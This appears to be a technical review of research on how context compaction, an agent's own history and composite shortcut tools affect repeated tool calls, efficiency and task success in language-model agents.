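The exact wording of the record matters little. At 150 other points where the agent had looped, the researchers compared versions of the history that were equal in length, so length cannot explain the differences. The agent repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record and 43.3% with none. The rate was 17.6% when a single line gave the call and its result, and 16.5% when that line was in the summary. A summary that includes this line can therefore replace the record almost completely, at least for the next step.

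### Continuing the same episode with and without a summary

Real compaction replaces many steps at once with a summary. Min and colleagues studied this in August 2026 on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. MiniMax-M3 was the agent and also wrote the summaries, using OpenClaw's compaction prompt.

The researchers restored the apps to their state at 590 compaction boundaries and had the agent continue from each one under two conditions. In one, it saw the recent steps in their original form, after any summary from an earlier compaction. In the other, it saw the new summary and only the latest turn in full. The researchers ran each condition three or five times per boundary, 4,640 continuations in total, and the agent took up to five actions with the real tools in each.

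An action counted as blocked if it caused an error in the app. It counted as repeated if the agent had already made the same call before the boundary or earlier in the continuation, whatever the call returned. At the first action after compaction, the summary added 0.108 blocked actions per continuation, or about 11 per 100 continuations. It added only 0.031 repeated calls per continuation at the first action, but this increase was larger at the second action and stayed above zero through the fifth.

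This order makes sense if the agent has lost a detail such as the exact name of a parameter, because it would first run into an error and then go back to look the name up. Both versions started from the same state of the apps, so the comparison identifies the effect of one compaction on the next few actions. It does not show why the compaction had that effect. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have lacked information, received a distorted account of its progress or made poor use of a good summary.

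They also measured how much influence the recent steps kept over the agent's next action. At many decision points, they sampled 24 actions from the full history and 24 from each of three shortened contexts, and compared how often each API call came up. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over calls, the total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \lvert P(a) - Q(a)\rvert.$$

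This measure is 0 if the agent makes each call equally often in both contexts and 1 if the two contexts have no calls in common. The researchers corrected the measure for the differences that random sampling alone would produce.

When the agent saw the previous summary and the recent steps word for word, the distance from its behaviour with the full history was 0.149. With a new summary that also covered the recent steps, the distance was 0.233. When the researchers left out the recent steps, it was 0.289. Summarizing the recent steps therefore closed 40% of the gap between omitting them and keeping them word for word (0.056 of 0.140).

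The researchers did not execute these sampled actions, and a different action may be no worse, so the distances show lost influence but not wasted work. A check at the end of episodes comes closer to showing waste. The researchers sampled the agent's next action ten times just before it had finished a task. With a budget of about 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 66.6% of samples with the full history and 44.6% with a summary. In many of the other samples, it kept working on a task that was already complete.

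### Why simple truncation often did as well

Oddly, the agent ended the task most often, in 77.2% of samples, when the harness had only dropped the oldest turns (truncation). Over whole episodes on 147 AppWorld tasks, truncation matched or slightly beat summaries at budgets of about 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summaries were clearly better only at the tightest budget, where the agent solved 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with truncation.

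One reason is that AppWorld preserves its data, so an agent that has forgotten a contact or a payment after truncation can recover it with another call to the app. Truncation also leaves the latest actions and results unchanged, so the agent can easily see how far it has got. A summary replaces those steps with a description of progress and plans, and the agent has to infer its position from that. Min and colleagues expect summaries to do better in tasks where the agent cannot recover lost facts.

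Truncation and summaries did not tie on a separate set of 168 tasks with a budget of 4,096 tokens. The MiniMax agent solved 92.1% of the easy tasks with truncation and 87.7% with OpenClaw's summaries, but on the hard tasks it solved 33.3% with truncation and 60.3% with summaries. Easy tasks have short histories, so there was little to cut, whereas on hard tasks the agent lost most of its earlier work. Kimi K2.7 Code, another large model, did better with truncation overall, at 58.3% compared with 46.1%. Whether summaries work better than truncation seems to depend on the length of the task and on how well the model writes and uses summaries.

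### The effect of a single compaction on the rest of the episode

Five actions are too few to show whether an agent recovers. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) let each continuation run to the end in a follow-up study, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*. At each of 197 compaction boundaries from 82 AppWorld episodes, they ran nine continuations with the summary and nine without it. They switched off all later compactions so that any difference came from the one they were studying.

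The summary lengthened the average continuation at 151 of the 197 boundaries, but usually not by much. It added more than five steps at only 12 boundaries and more than ten at three. It lowered the success rate of the continuations by more than 50 percentage points at only 11 boundaries.

If summaries had no effect on length, chance would make the continuation longer at no more than about half of the boundaries, well below the 151 observed. The researchers report the same overall pattern in two other benchmarks, but the evidence there that small delays are common is weaker. Continuations became longer at 109 of 211 boundaries in OfficeBench, which covers work with documents, spreadsheets and email, and at 95 of 200 in a simulation of customer service for a shop. Chance could produce both results, unless many of the other boundaries showed no difference. Large delays were rare in all three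 benchmarks.

In one case, an agent had to read an internet bill, find the user's roommates and send each of them a payment request. Before compaction, it had read the instructions for logging in to the file system and the phone app. The summary mentioned this but described the instructions only in general terms, without the exact calls. All continuations completed the task, but those with the summary took 14 steps on average instead of 9, because the agent opened the login instructions again and logged in to the apps one at a time. When the researchers had the model write new summaries with the same prompt, the agent needed 17, 14 and 13 steps, so the delay was not specific to one summary.

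Other faults occurred by chance. The researchers also had the model write new summaries at seven boundaries where the original summary had reduced success, and the fault did not return at three of them. These experiments therefore measure the effect of a particular summary, which can differ considerably from the average effect of the method that produced it.

The follow-up also found that compaction reduces reliability before it makes tasks unsolvable. GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 each attempted 90 AppWorld tasks three times at each of several budgets. As the budget shrank, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts fell much faster than the share solved at least once. In the August study, MiniMax-M3 attempted each of the 168 test tasks twice. Compaction with OpenClaw's prompt lowered the share of tasks solved both times from 77.4% to 59.5%, and the share solved at least once from 94.0%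 to 83.3%.

Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. If the chance of solving a task falls from 95% to 80% per attempt, the chance of solving it three times in a row falls from 86% to 51%, while the chance of at least one success stays above 99%. Any moderate disturbance would therefore look like a loss of reliability. But the result is still evidence against the idea that compaction mainly makes certain tasks impossible, because then the share of tasks solved every time and the share solved at least once would fall by about the same amount. It also means that a single run per task can miss much of the damage.

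### Small models, tight budgets and recoverable information

Chen and colleagues ran the deletion test only on Qwen3-8B, which solved 31.7% of the CodeGym tasks even with its full history. Deletion might affect stronger models less, because they could infer from other traces in their context that they had already made a call. Summaries raised the loop rate by 28 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, but by only 10 for Qwen3-14B and 13 for Qwen3-32B. Still, in *CliffCompaction*, the larger Kimi K2.7 re-read more files under every form of compaction. It made 2.35 additional re-reads per coding task after summaries and between 3.80 and 5.04 with methods that discard tool outputs. Some of these re-reads were probably useful.

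The token budgets are also far smaller than those in ordinary use. Min and colleagues chose limits of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens in the follow-up so that each task would include two or three compactions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* notes that most harnesses wait until the window is 90–95% full, which means a history of at least 180,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window. Compaction then happens much less often but replaces far more work each time. The CodeGym results suggest that larger budgets lead to fewer loops, but the tasks took only a dozen or so steps, so the results don't show what happens when a summary replaces two hundred steps.

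Finally, CodeGym and AppWorld both let an agent recover much of what it has lost by calling a tool again, so forgetting tends to show up as repeated calls, though it can show up in other ways. In another case from the follow-up, a user asked how much money had come in from coworkers since a certain date. The agent had found 36 payments totaling 1,676 but had not yet checked who sent them. The summary dropped the restriction to coworkers and presented the total as the answer. In two of three continuations, the agent immediately submitted 1,676, although the correct answer was 786. The phone's contact list would have shown which senders were coworkers, but without the restriction the agent had no reason to check it, so it failed without repeating any calls.

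## Why agents also repeat themselves with the full history in view

Agents repeat many calls for reasons other than forgetting. In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues found looping actions in 29.0% of Qwen3-8B's episodes even when the agent could see its full history.

One rival explanation is that the history itself encourages repetition. A language model learns to predict how a text continues, and texts often continue in the way they began. If an agent's history contains twenty searches in a row, the model may search again whether or not another search is useful. Showing the agent more of its history could then make repetition worse, whereas it should reduce any repetition caused by forgetting.

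An agent may also repeat a call because it makes poor use of the result, rather than because it has forgotten the call or is imitating it. For example, it may read an error message or an empty search result and not treat it as a reason to try something else.

### Where the tendency to copy comes from

Researchers studied repetition in language models before they were widely used as agents, and *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) reviews this work. In 2019, several groups looked for ways to stop models from getting stuck on the same phrases in open-ended text. In 2022, Xu and colleagues found that the problem reinforces itself, because the more often a sentence appears in a model's context, the more likely the model is to write it again.

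Olsson and colleagues described a mechanism for such copying in the same year. Language models contain attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens into the prediction of the next one. Some of these, which the researchers named induction heads, look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and favour whatever came after it. If the context has the form

$$\ldots\ A\ B\ \ldots\ A,$$

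the head makes $B$ more likely as the next token. Suppose an agent has already called `read_file("config.py")`. As soon as it starts to write `read_file(` again, an induction head raises the probability of `"config.py"`. Every copied token sets up the match for the next, so the model can reproduce a whole call this way. Models also contain a counterweight. McDougall and colleagues described a head in 2023 that suppresses copying.

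These studies examined models that wrote text without receiving any outside response. They show where a habit of copying could come from, but an agent gets a result after every tool call, and that result may influence its next step more than the habit does.

Self-reinforcing repetition should also look different from forgetting. For example, if an agent has a 5% chance of repeating a call, and each repeat in its history doubles the odds of another, the chance rises to about 46% after four repeats. If the agent repeats a call because it has forgotten the original, another repeat should become less likely, because the first repeat restores the missing record.

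### Signs of imitation in agents

In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that agents imitate their own earlier replies. They examined attention weights, which show how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. When an agent wrote the tenth token of a reply, it drew heavily on tokens around the tenth position of its earlier replies. As the history grew, the share of attention on the agent's own replies rose, while the share on observations stayed about the same.

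Attention weights alone don't prove that the agent imitates itself, because replies in a fixed format line up to some extent even if the agent chooses every action afresh. But all three models that Wan and colleagues tested also scored lower on average with the full history than with only the latest six rounds, although GPT-4o-mini did better with the full history in the household simulation ALFWorld.

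Google's developers noticed something similar in 2025 when an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon. Once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The model accepts about a million tokens, so the context window was not full. The developers call this observation anecdotal. Getting stuck could also have caused the long history, since a stuck agent keeps acting and each action adds to the context.

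Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraHorizon*, measured how predictable an agent's writing becomes over an episode. Their benchmark asks agents to discover hidden rules. In one task, the agent walks across a grid and has to work out how five letters affect its score and energy. The researchers calculated the entropy of each token the agent wrote,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th possible token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain what comes next and high when many tokens are about equally likely.

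Luo and colleagues analysed entropy for only one model, GLM-4.5. Its median entropy fell over the course of the episode in all three of the benchmark's environments, then rose near the end, when the agent wrote its final answer. They interpret the fall as "in-context locking", meaning that the agent holds on to its early assumptions and habits. Allowing GLM-4.5 more steps did not reliably help it either. In a task about the genetics of an invented organism, it scored best with 25 steps and did worse with more.

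However, entropy would also fall in an agent that was making progress, because it becomes less uncertain as it learns the rules and its later replies contain more names and numbers already in the context. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once there were more than 200, so the agent did not always have its full history. The entropy curve is consistent with imitation, but it is equally consistent with several other explanations.

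The same problem arises when one looks at which tools an agent chooses. Jia and Li (2026), in *AutoTool*, recorded 6,014 calls in 322 episodes of ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. They calculated how uncertain the next tool was, given the tools that came just before it:

| What one knows | Entropy of the next tool | Equivalent number of equally likely tools |
|---|---|---|
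| Only how often the agent uses each tool | 3.50 bits | about 11 |
| The previous tool | 2.52 bits | about 6 |
| The previous two tools | 1.93 bits | about 4 |

After `go_to`, for example, the agent called `look_around` 88.7% of the time. Jia and Li call this predictability "tool usage inertia". Looking around after entering a room is sensible, and an agent that does so in five rooms learns something new each time. When past statistics make the next tool clear enough, Jia and Li's system picks it without calling the language model. This reduced inference costs by up to 30% while agents made similar progress on their tasks.

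Models don't always continue a pattern, either. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) had six models choose between two actions ten times in a row, with instructions to choose each action half the time. In some sequences the models could see their earlier choices, and in others they could not. Google's Gemma 4 chose one of the actions 74% of the time when it couldn't see its earlier choices, but chose each action exactly five times in all 48 sequences when it could.

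Five of the six models mostly alternated when they could see their earlier choices, switching action in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions. Only Nemotron tended to stay with one action, choosing it eight or nine times out of ten in 26 of its 48 sequences. The instructions asked for a mixture, which gave the models a reason to vary their choices that an agent looking for a file lacks. Still, the experiment shows that a visible record can reduce repetition when the task gives the model a reason to vary its choices.

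### Repeating a call that has just failed

Failed calls are useful for studying why agents repeat themselves, because a failure gives the agent a reason to do something else. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of planning on questions that agents had to answer with a database or Wikipedia. A step-by-step agent chose one call, saw the result and then chose the next. A full-horizon agent wrote the whole sequence of calls in advance and revised it only if a call failed.

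The step-by-step agent saw the question and all its earlier calls and results before each choice. The full-horizon agent saw the same kind of record whenever it had to revise its plan. Although neither had lost any of this history, they differed greatly in how often they repeated themselves. The table gives the share of questions on which each agent repeated at least one earlier call with the same tool and arguments. GrailQA uses a database, and HotpotQA uses Wikipedia. Each HotpotQA task here combines several questions.

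| Model | GrailQA, step by step | GrailQA, full horizon | HotpotQA, step by step | HotpotQA, full horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.3% | 1.9% | 45.5% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% | 39.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

The step-by-step Gemini agent often repeated a call right after it had failed or returned nothing. When the researchers limited the HotpotQA search tool to a single document, so that more searches failed, the share of questions with a repeated call rose to 66.9% for the step-by-step agent and 13.9% for the full-horizon agent.

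In one of these episodes, the agent had to find out whether John Schlesinger or Barbara Albert, both film directors, had also been a writer and producer. The step-by-step agent searched for Schlesinger's occupations with three different wordings, all of which failed, and then repeated the third search word for word. Just before the repeat, it described the first searches in its reasoning as still under way. The full-horizon agent also failed several times, but after each failure it wrote a new plan, either turning to Albert or rewording a search.

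A missing record cannot explain the repeated search, because the failed call and its result were in view. But the record contained only calls and results, so the agent may still have forgotten the reasoning that led to its earlier searches and what it had concluded from them.

Imitation is a possible cause, but a failed call in the context cannot be enough to trigger it, because the full-horizon agent also had failed calls in its context. What the agent has to write next may matter more. The step-by-step agent adds one call to a list of single calls, so it can easily copy the last one. The full-horizon agent has to write a plan that leads to the answer. Otani and colleagues suggest that writing this plan makes the agent rethink its approach, and that replanning only after failures gives it fewer chances to retry hastily. They did not test either idea separately.

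Poor use of feedback describes the behaviour well but doesn't explain it. The behaviour also seems to depend on the model, because GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B hardly ever repeated a call in the same step-by-step setup. Some of the retries may have been reasonable. The HotpotQA search tool is an agent that reads documents and writes a short answer, so a second attempt could give a different answer.

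### Too little history and too much

If a record can both prevent and encourage repetition, an agent might do best with a history of medium length. *IndustryNav* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested different lengths in simulated warehouses, where an agent must reach a given point without hitting shelves, workers or forklifts. At each step, the agent receives a camera image, its own position and the position of the goal. It can also receive a record of its position, action and distance from the goal at each of its latest steps.

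Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the goal in 9.38% of tasks with no record of its earlier steps, 59.38% with the latest five steps and 46.88% with the latest ten. The first increase makes sense because the agent is instructed to turn if it has tried to move forward and its position has not changed, which it cannot detect without a record. GLM-5.3-Flash improved from 13.55% to 41.67% when it received the latest five steps.

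The drop in success between five and ten steps is less certain. The benchmark has 96 tasks, so the percentages correspond to 57 and 45 successes, and a difference of 12 could be chance if each length was tested once. If the drop is real, imitation is only one possible reason. Li and colleagues suspect that the older steps contained outdated information, which is plausible in a warehouse where people and vehicles move around. They did not count repeated actions, but obstacles blocked the smallest share of forward moves when the record was longest. That is hard to reconcile with an agent copying its own failed moves, though it might have copied other actions, such as turns.

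Less accurate information can sometimes help an agent avoid repeating itself. Gumaan describes a 2026 experiment by Zenkri and Brock in which an agent had to solve a mechanical puzzle. When the researchers made the agent's observations less accurate, its success rate rose by a factor of up to 2.85, which they attributed to fewer loops of repeated actions.

### A test that separates the causes

We can't tell from success rates which explanation is right, because a longer history changes too many things at once. A better test changes only the record of one call, as Chen and colleagues did in *DeLoop*. The researcher can delete the record, show it several times, or reword the call or its result. The table shows how each change should affect repetition, compared with a history that contains the unchanged record once.

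| Change to the history | If the agent repeats because it forgets | If it imitates its history | If it makes poor use of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the record | More repeats | Fewer repeats | Little change |
| Show the same call two or three times | No more repeats | More repeats | Little change |
| Describe the attempt without quoting the call | Little change | Fewer repeats | Little change |
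| Make the error message clearer | Little change | Little change | Fewer repeats, if the message was hard to understand |

Gumaan ran most of these comparisons on six small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The main tasks took place in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. He took correct calls and introduced typical mistakes, such as a missing argument. He then measured how likely the model was to write the faulty call before and after it had seen that call fail. If $C$ is the context before the attempt, $a$ the faulty call, $o$ the error message and $\pi(a \mid C)$ the probability that the model writes $a$ in that context, the "corrective gain" is

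$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi\big(a \mid C \oplus (a, o)\big),$$

where $\oplus$ means that the harness adds the call and the message to the context. A model that learns from the failure has a positive $G$.

$G$ was negative for all six models, so the failure made them more likely to write the same call again. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the faulty one rose from 6% before the failure to 54% afterwards. When the models always chose the most likely token, they never wrote the faulty call before seeing it, but reproduced it exactly in an average of 19% of cases afterwards. The rate ranged from zero for two models to 43% for the smallest.

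To find out whether the call or the error message was responsible, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral reply that only acknowledged the call. This splits the change into two parts:

$$-G = \Delta_{\text{copy}} + \Delta_{\text{sem}}.$$

$\Delta_{\text{copy}}$ is the effect of having the call in the context with the neutral reply, and $\Delta_{\text{sem}}$ is the additional effect of the error message. Both are differences in the natural logarithm of a probability, measured in nats. For the largest model, $\Delta_{\text{copy}}$ was 11.67 nats and $\Delta_{\text{sem}}$ was 2.24. Across the six models, the presence of the call accounted for 83% of the total effect. In the office tasks, the error message raised the probability of the faulty call slightly further, when it should have made $\Delta_{\text{sem}}$ clearly negative. Gumaan suggests that this is because an error message usually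 names the tool and the argument again.

The other comparisons also point to imitation. In two of the models, showing the same call failing twice instead of once raised its log-probability by 3.33 nats, making the call about 28 times as likely. Showing it three times raised the log-probability by 4.03 nats, making the call about 56 times as likely. A more detailed error message made no measurable difference. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect in the six models.

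Removing the record made the faulty call less likely in these measurements but made immediate repeats far more common in *DeLoop*, probably because the calls had different sources. Gumaan wrote the faulty calls himself, so the models were unlikely to make them until they appeared in the context. In *DeLoop*, the agent had chosen the call itself, so it was likely to choose it again from the same starting point.

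A further experiment supports this explanation. Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 office tasks and make its own mistakes. With the ordinary history, 31% of its failed calls exactly repeated a call that had already failed in the same episode. In the worst case, the agent repeated the same failing call in all five remaining steps. When the harness deleted each failed attempt, the share of repeats rose to 80%. The agent always chose the most likely token, so the same context led to the same call. An agent with some randomness would probably repeat itself less. When the harness described the failure instead of quoting the call, the share was 16%, but with so few tasks, the drop from 31% could be due to chance.

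Forgetting and imitation can therefore both lead the same agent to repeat itself. If the record of a call is in view, the agent can see that it has already made the call, which removes a reason to repeat it, but it also has the exact words to copy. Losing the record seems to do more harm than keeping it when the agent would choose the call anyway, but the record itself can be the main cause of the repeat when the agent would otherwise avoid the call.

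It is unclear how far this applies to larger models. Within each model family, the larger version copied less. A line fitted through all six models suggests that the effect disappears at about 38 billion parameters, but the estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model is left out at a time, and Gumaan advises against relying on it. Gemini 3 Flash's repeated searches show that much more capable models can also repeat a failed call. But Otani and colleagues did not vary how often the call appeared in the history, so their results do not show whether the model was copying.

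## What a shortcut tool saves and what it hides

Even when an agent doesn't repeat steps, it can waste work by calling a tool that does more than the task requires. A shortcut tool runs several operations in one call, so the model makes one decision instead of several, but it cannot react to anything that happens between the first operation and the last.

### Shortcut tools as options

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, had a theory of multi-step actions long before language-model agents existed. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) use the term "option" for a course of action that can last several steps. The agent may start an option only in the states that belong to its initiation set $\mathcal{I}$. While the option runs, its policy $\pi$ selects the actions, and its termination condition $\beta$ gives the probability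 that it stops in each state. For example, a robot may start a door-opening option only where there is a door. The policy makes the robot reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open.

Suppose the agent starts option $o$ in state $s$ at time $t$, and the option runs for $k$ steps. Its value is

$$Q^\mu(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} + \gamma^k V^\mu(s_{t+k})\,\big].$$

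Here $r_{t+1}$ to $r_{t+k}$ are the rewards for the $k$ steps, each negative if its step only costs money. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. $V^\mu(s_{t+k})$ is the value of the state in which the option stops, assuming the agent then keeps choosing options by its usual policy $\mu$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen, including different values of $k$.

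An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step, so the formula applies to atomic tools as well. With $k = 1$, the agent chooses again at $s_{t+1}$ and can use what it has just learned. With a longer option, it can't choose again until $s_{t+k}$. Sutton and colleagues showed that an agent can do better than planned if it is allowed to interrupt a running option.

The formula assumes that the agent has access to the state, but a language-model agent has access only to its history. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the three parts of an option in terms of histories. In the paper's system, the initiation set contains every possible history, so the agent may call any shortcut at any time, even when it makes no sense. The formula also leaves out the computation needed for each decision, which for a language-model agent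 is a model call.

### Counting one task in two ways

Suppose an agent has to find a product's launch date in a company's files. It can make three atomic calls, to search for the right file, read it and extract the date, or make one call to a composite tool that does all three. The table leaves out the final model call, in which the agent writes its answer.

| What the agent already has | Atomic tools: model calls | Atomic tools: operations | Composite tool: model calls | Composite tool: operations |
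|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The path of the file | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The text of the file | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The agent sees one observation per model call. If it starts from nothing and uses atomic tools, it sees the list of files, the text and the date. With the composite tool, it sees only the date. If the agent has already read the file, the composite tool saves no model calls and repeats two operations. A log that counts only model calls would then show no difference between using the composite tool and using atomic tools.

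The missing observations can matter. Suppose the search finds a draft plan from March and the final plan from June. An agent that sees both titles can open the final plan, but a composite tool that always opens the first result may return the date from the draft, and the agent could not detect the mistake from the output.

### Fewer model calls, more operations

In *HyperTool*, Du and colleagues measured how much the two counts can differ. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to write blocks of code that call several tools and return only the final result, and trained another copy on the same tasks to call tools one at a time. They then tested both agents on MCP-Universe, a benchmark with tasks in finance, navigation, code repositories and web search.

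| | One tool at a time | Blocks of code |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 20.92% | 33.33% |
| Calls the model made | 26.92 | 20.76 |
| Tool operations | 26.92 | 47.55 |
| Tokens | 955,000 | 816,000 |

The agent that wrote blocks made 23% fewer model calls, but those calls ran 77% more tool operations. Counting only model calls would make the agent look more efficient than it was. The extra operations were not necessarily wasted, since the agent also solved more tasks.

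One task shows why the blocks helped. The agent had to find a café in Singapore that would take about as long to reach by car from one building as on foot from another. A single block fetched the driving and walking times for all candidates, subtracted them and sorted the results. The best café had a difference of 158 seconds. Working step by step, the agent would have had to read all the times, including those it had no use for, and do the arithmetic itself.

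The benefit depended on the kind of task. In finance, the agent solved 62.5% of tasks with blocks and 32.5% without them, and it used 78% fewer tokens with blocks. In web search, blocks raised the share of tasks solved from 16% to 18%, but the agent used 60% more tokens. Du and colleagues interpret the extra tokens as deeper exploration, but two percentage points is a small gain for that much more use.

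Blocks also changed how the agent failed. Answering too early accounted for 29.8% of the failures with step-by-step calls and 54.9% with blocks. Other errors became rarer, which explains part of the rise, but the overall failure rate fell too little to explain all of it. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that a neat final result makes the agent overconfident, so it skips a needed check.

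An agent may also later need an intermediate result that an earlier block did not return. In this system, variables from one block are not available in the next, so the agent has to fetch the value again, and the repeated operation would be hidden inside another block.

This is good evidence for combining calls but weaker evidence for ready-made shortcut tools. The agent writes each block for the situation at hand, so it can leave out steps it has already completed, whereas a tool with a fixed procedure always runs the whole sequence.

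### Composite tools made from common sequences

*AgentSM* tests ready-made tools. Biswal and colleagues turned a sequence of tools $t_1, \ldots, t_k$ into a composite tool for their database agent if

$$\frac{f(t_1, \ldots, t_k)}{N} \geq \tau,$$

where $f$ is the number of recorded runs that contain the sequence, $N$ the total number of runs and $\tau$ a threshold that the researchers choose. They combined only tools from the same phase of the work, such as exploring the database or checking the answer, and limited the length of the sequences. A tool that the agent needed in several phases stayed separate. One of the composite tools, `local_exploration`, reads the background notes for a task and the description of the database. The agent often needs both at the start, when it has read neither.

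On a sample of 75 questions, the agent answered 52.0% correctly with composite tools and 16.2% without them. Without the tools, the average run took 20.76 steps instead of 15.99, and almost nine minutes instead of about four. Biswal and colleagues explain that a longer run is more likely to hit the step limit before the agent has an answer.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is hard to believe. A plain coding agent with neither composite tools nor AgentSM's store of earlier runs answered 24.7% of the full benchmark correctly. The agent that had the store but lacked composite tools scored lower, which is odd if the missing tools were the only cause. The two agents were tested on different sets of questions, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but something other than the five saved steps probably contributed to the effect.

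### How often the shortcut is the better choice

In the pilot study for *CIPO*, Li and colleagues found the shortcut better in 37% of states and the atomic tool better in 21%, with little difference in the rest. An agent that always took the shortcut would therefore choose wrongly in about one state in five, though less often than an agent that never took it.

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers judged these states. The closest it comes is the test from training, in which they replace one tool call, let the agent finish the task, and count the choice that leads to the higher reward as better. They replace a shortcut with its first atomic tool, and an atomic tool with the shortest suitable shortcut that contains it.

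For example, one shortcut writes a script and immediately runs it. The replacement only writes the script, so the agent can inspect or correct it before running it.

If the pilot used this test, its percentages depend on the reward. The reward includes one bonus for successfully using a relevant shortcut and another for needing fewer decisions, so it probably favours shortcuts in close cases. Each comparison also uses only one continuation per choice, and two runs of the same agent can easily score differently by chance.

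Standard training did not teach models to tell the states apart. Li and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate successful runs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards whole runs. After either kind of training, the model's use of shortcuts depended far too little on whether they were the better choice. This is understandable, because a reward for a run of ten decisions gives little information about any one of them. The researchers' own method adds the result of the paired test to the reward.

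Even after that training, the models used shortcuts for only about 15% of their decisions. They averaged 7.98 decisions per task to carry out 9.53 atomic operations, so shortcuts saved about one decision in six.

### Skills and single commands in NetHack

Cupiał and colleagues ran a broader comparison in NetHack, a computer game in which the player explores a dungeon with more than 50 levels. They wrote 78 skills, short programs such as `explore` and `fight_melee` that can carry out many game commands in a row. A skill stops early if the player loses health or a new enemy comes within reach. Fourteen language models played with single commands only, with skills only, and with both. The study measured progress by using games by human players to estimate how likely someone who has got that far is to win.

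| Average per game | Single commands | Both | Skills only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest level reached | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Tokens | 6.72 million | 3.54 million | 1.74 million |
| Cost | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Skills nearly tripled progress. They also cut the cost by 86%, mainly because the models made about a fifth as many calls. GPT-5 accounts for most of the average cost, but the other thirteen models saved a similar proportion. The models could see only their last five turns, and five skills usually cover more of the game than five single commands. Skills may therefore also have helped by letting the models see further back in the game, but the experiment did not test this separately.

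Agents with both kinds of action made 95% as much progress as agents with skills only, at 2.3 times the cost. The difference in progress is small compared with the variation between models. The eight models that reasoned before acting made about 2.6% progress either way. The six that acted without reasoning made about 1.2% with skills only and 0.9% with both. Those six were mostly older models, so the lack of reasoning may not be the cause of the drop. Still, a model with both kinds of action has to choose between them at every turn, and some models apparently chose badly.

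Du and colleagues saw something similar. Their agent solved 33.33% of tasks when it had to write everything as a block of code, and 26.85% when it could also make ordinary tool calls. The restricted agent could still put a single call in a block, and it did so in 44% of its blocks. The researchers suspect that switching between two formats was difficult for a small model.

In NetHack, single commands were useful when no skill fitted the situation. In one game, GPT-5 was standing in a vault when a guard demanded that it drop its gold. None of the skills could do this, and `explore` returned without making a move. GPT-5 opened and closed unrelated menus and walked north and back before using single commands to drop all 650 gold pieces and follow the corridor out. It then went back to `explore`. In another game, `fight_ranged` returned a message that the player had no suitable weapon, so GPT-5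 used single commands to throw a javelin and killed the monster.

To test this more systematically, the researchers removed one group of skills at a time and had Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, play 64 games under each condition. The performance of agents with only skills fell most when they lost those for exploration, navigation and search, which include using stairs, and they could then hardly get any deeper into the dungeon. Agents that also had single commands generally declined less, because they could carry out some of the missing behaviour step by step. But losing the exploration skills still lowered their performance more than any other removal, so single commands only partly replaced the skills.

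### When a shortcut is worth it

A simple cost comparison brings these results together. Suppose a shortcut consists of $m$ operations, and the agent has already completed the first $d$ of them. A model call costs $c_M$ and a tool operation $c_T$. Finishing the job with atomic tools costs $(m-d)(c_M + c_T)$, while the shortcut costs $c_M + m\,c_T$. There is also a probability $p$ that the shortcut goes wrong where an agent working step by step would have noticed the problem, and recovering from this costs $L$ on average. The shortcut is cheaper if

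$$(m - d - 1)\,c_M > d\,c_T + p\,L.$$

A shortcut tool is worth using when the model calls it saves would cost more than repeating finished operations plus the expected cost of mistakes.

For the search for a launch date, $m = 3$. Suppose a model call costs 5 cents, a tool operation 1 cent and a recovery 20 cents. If the agent has done nothing yet, the shortcut saves money on average if it goes wrong less than 50% of the time. If the agent already has the file's path, the limit falls to 20%. If it has read the file, the shortcut can't save money. The cost of a model call, $c_M$, rises as the history grows, so avoiding a call saves more.

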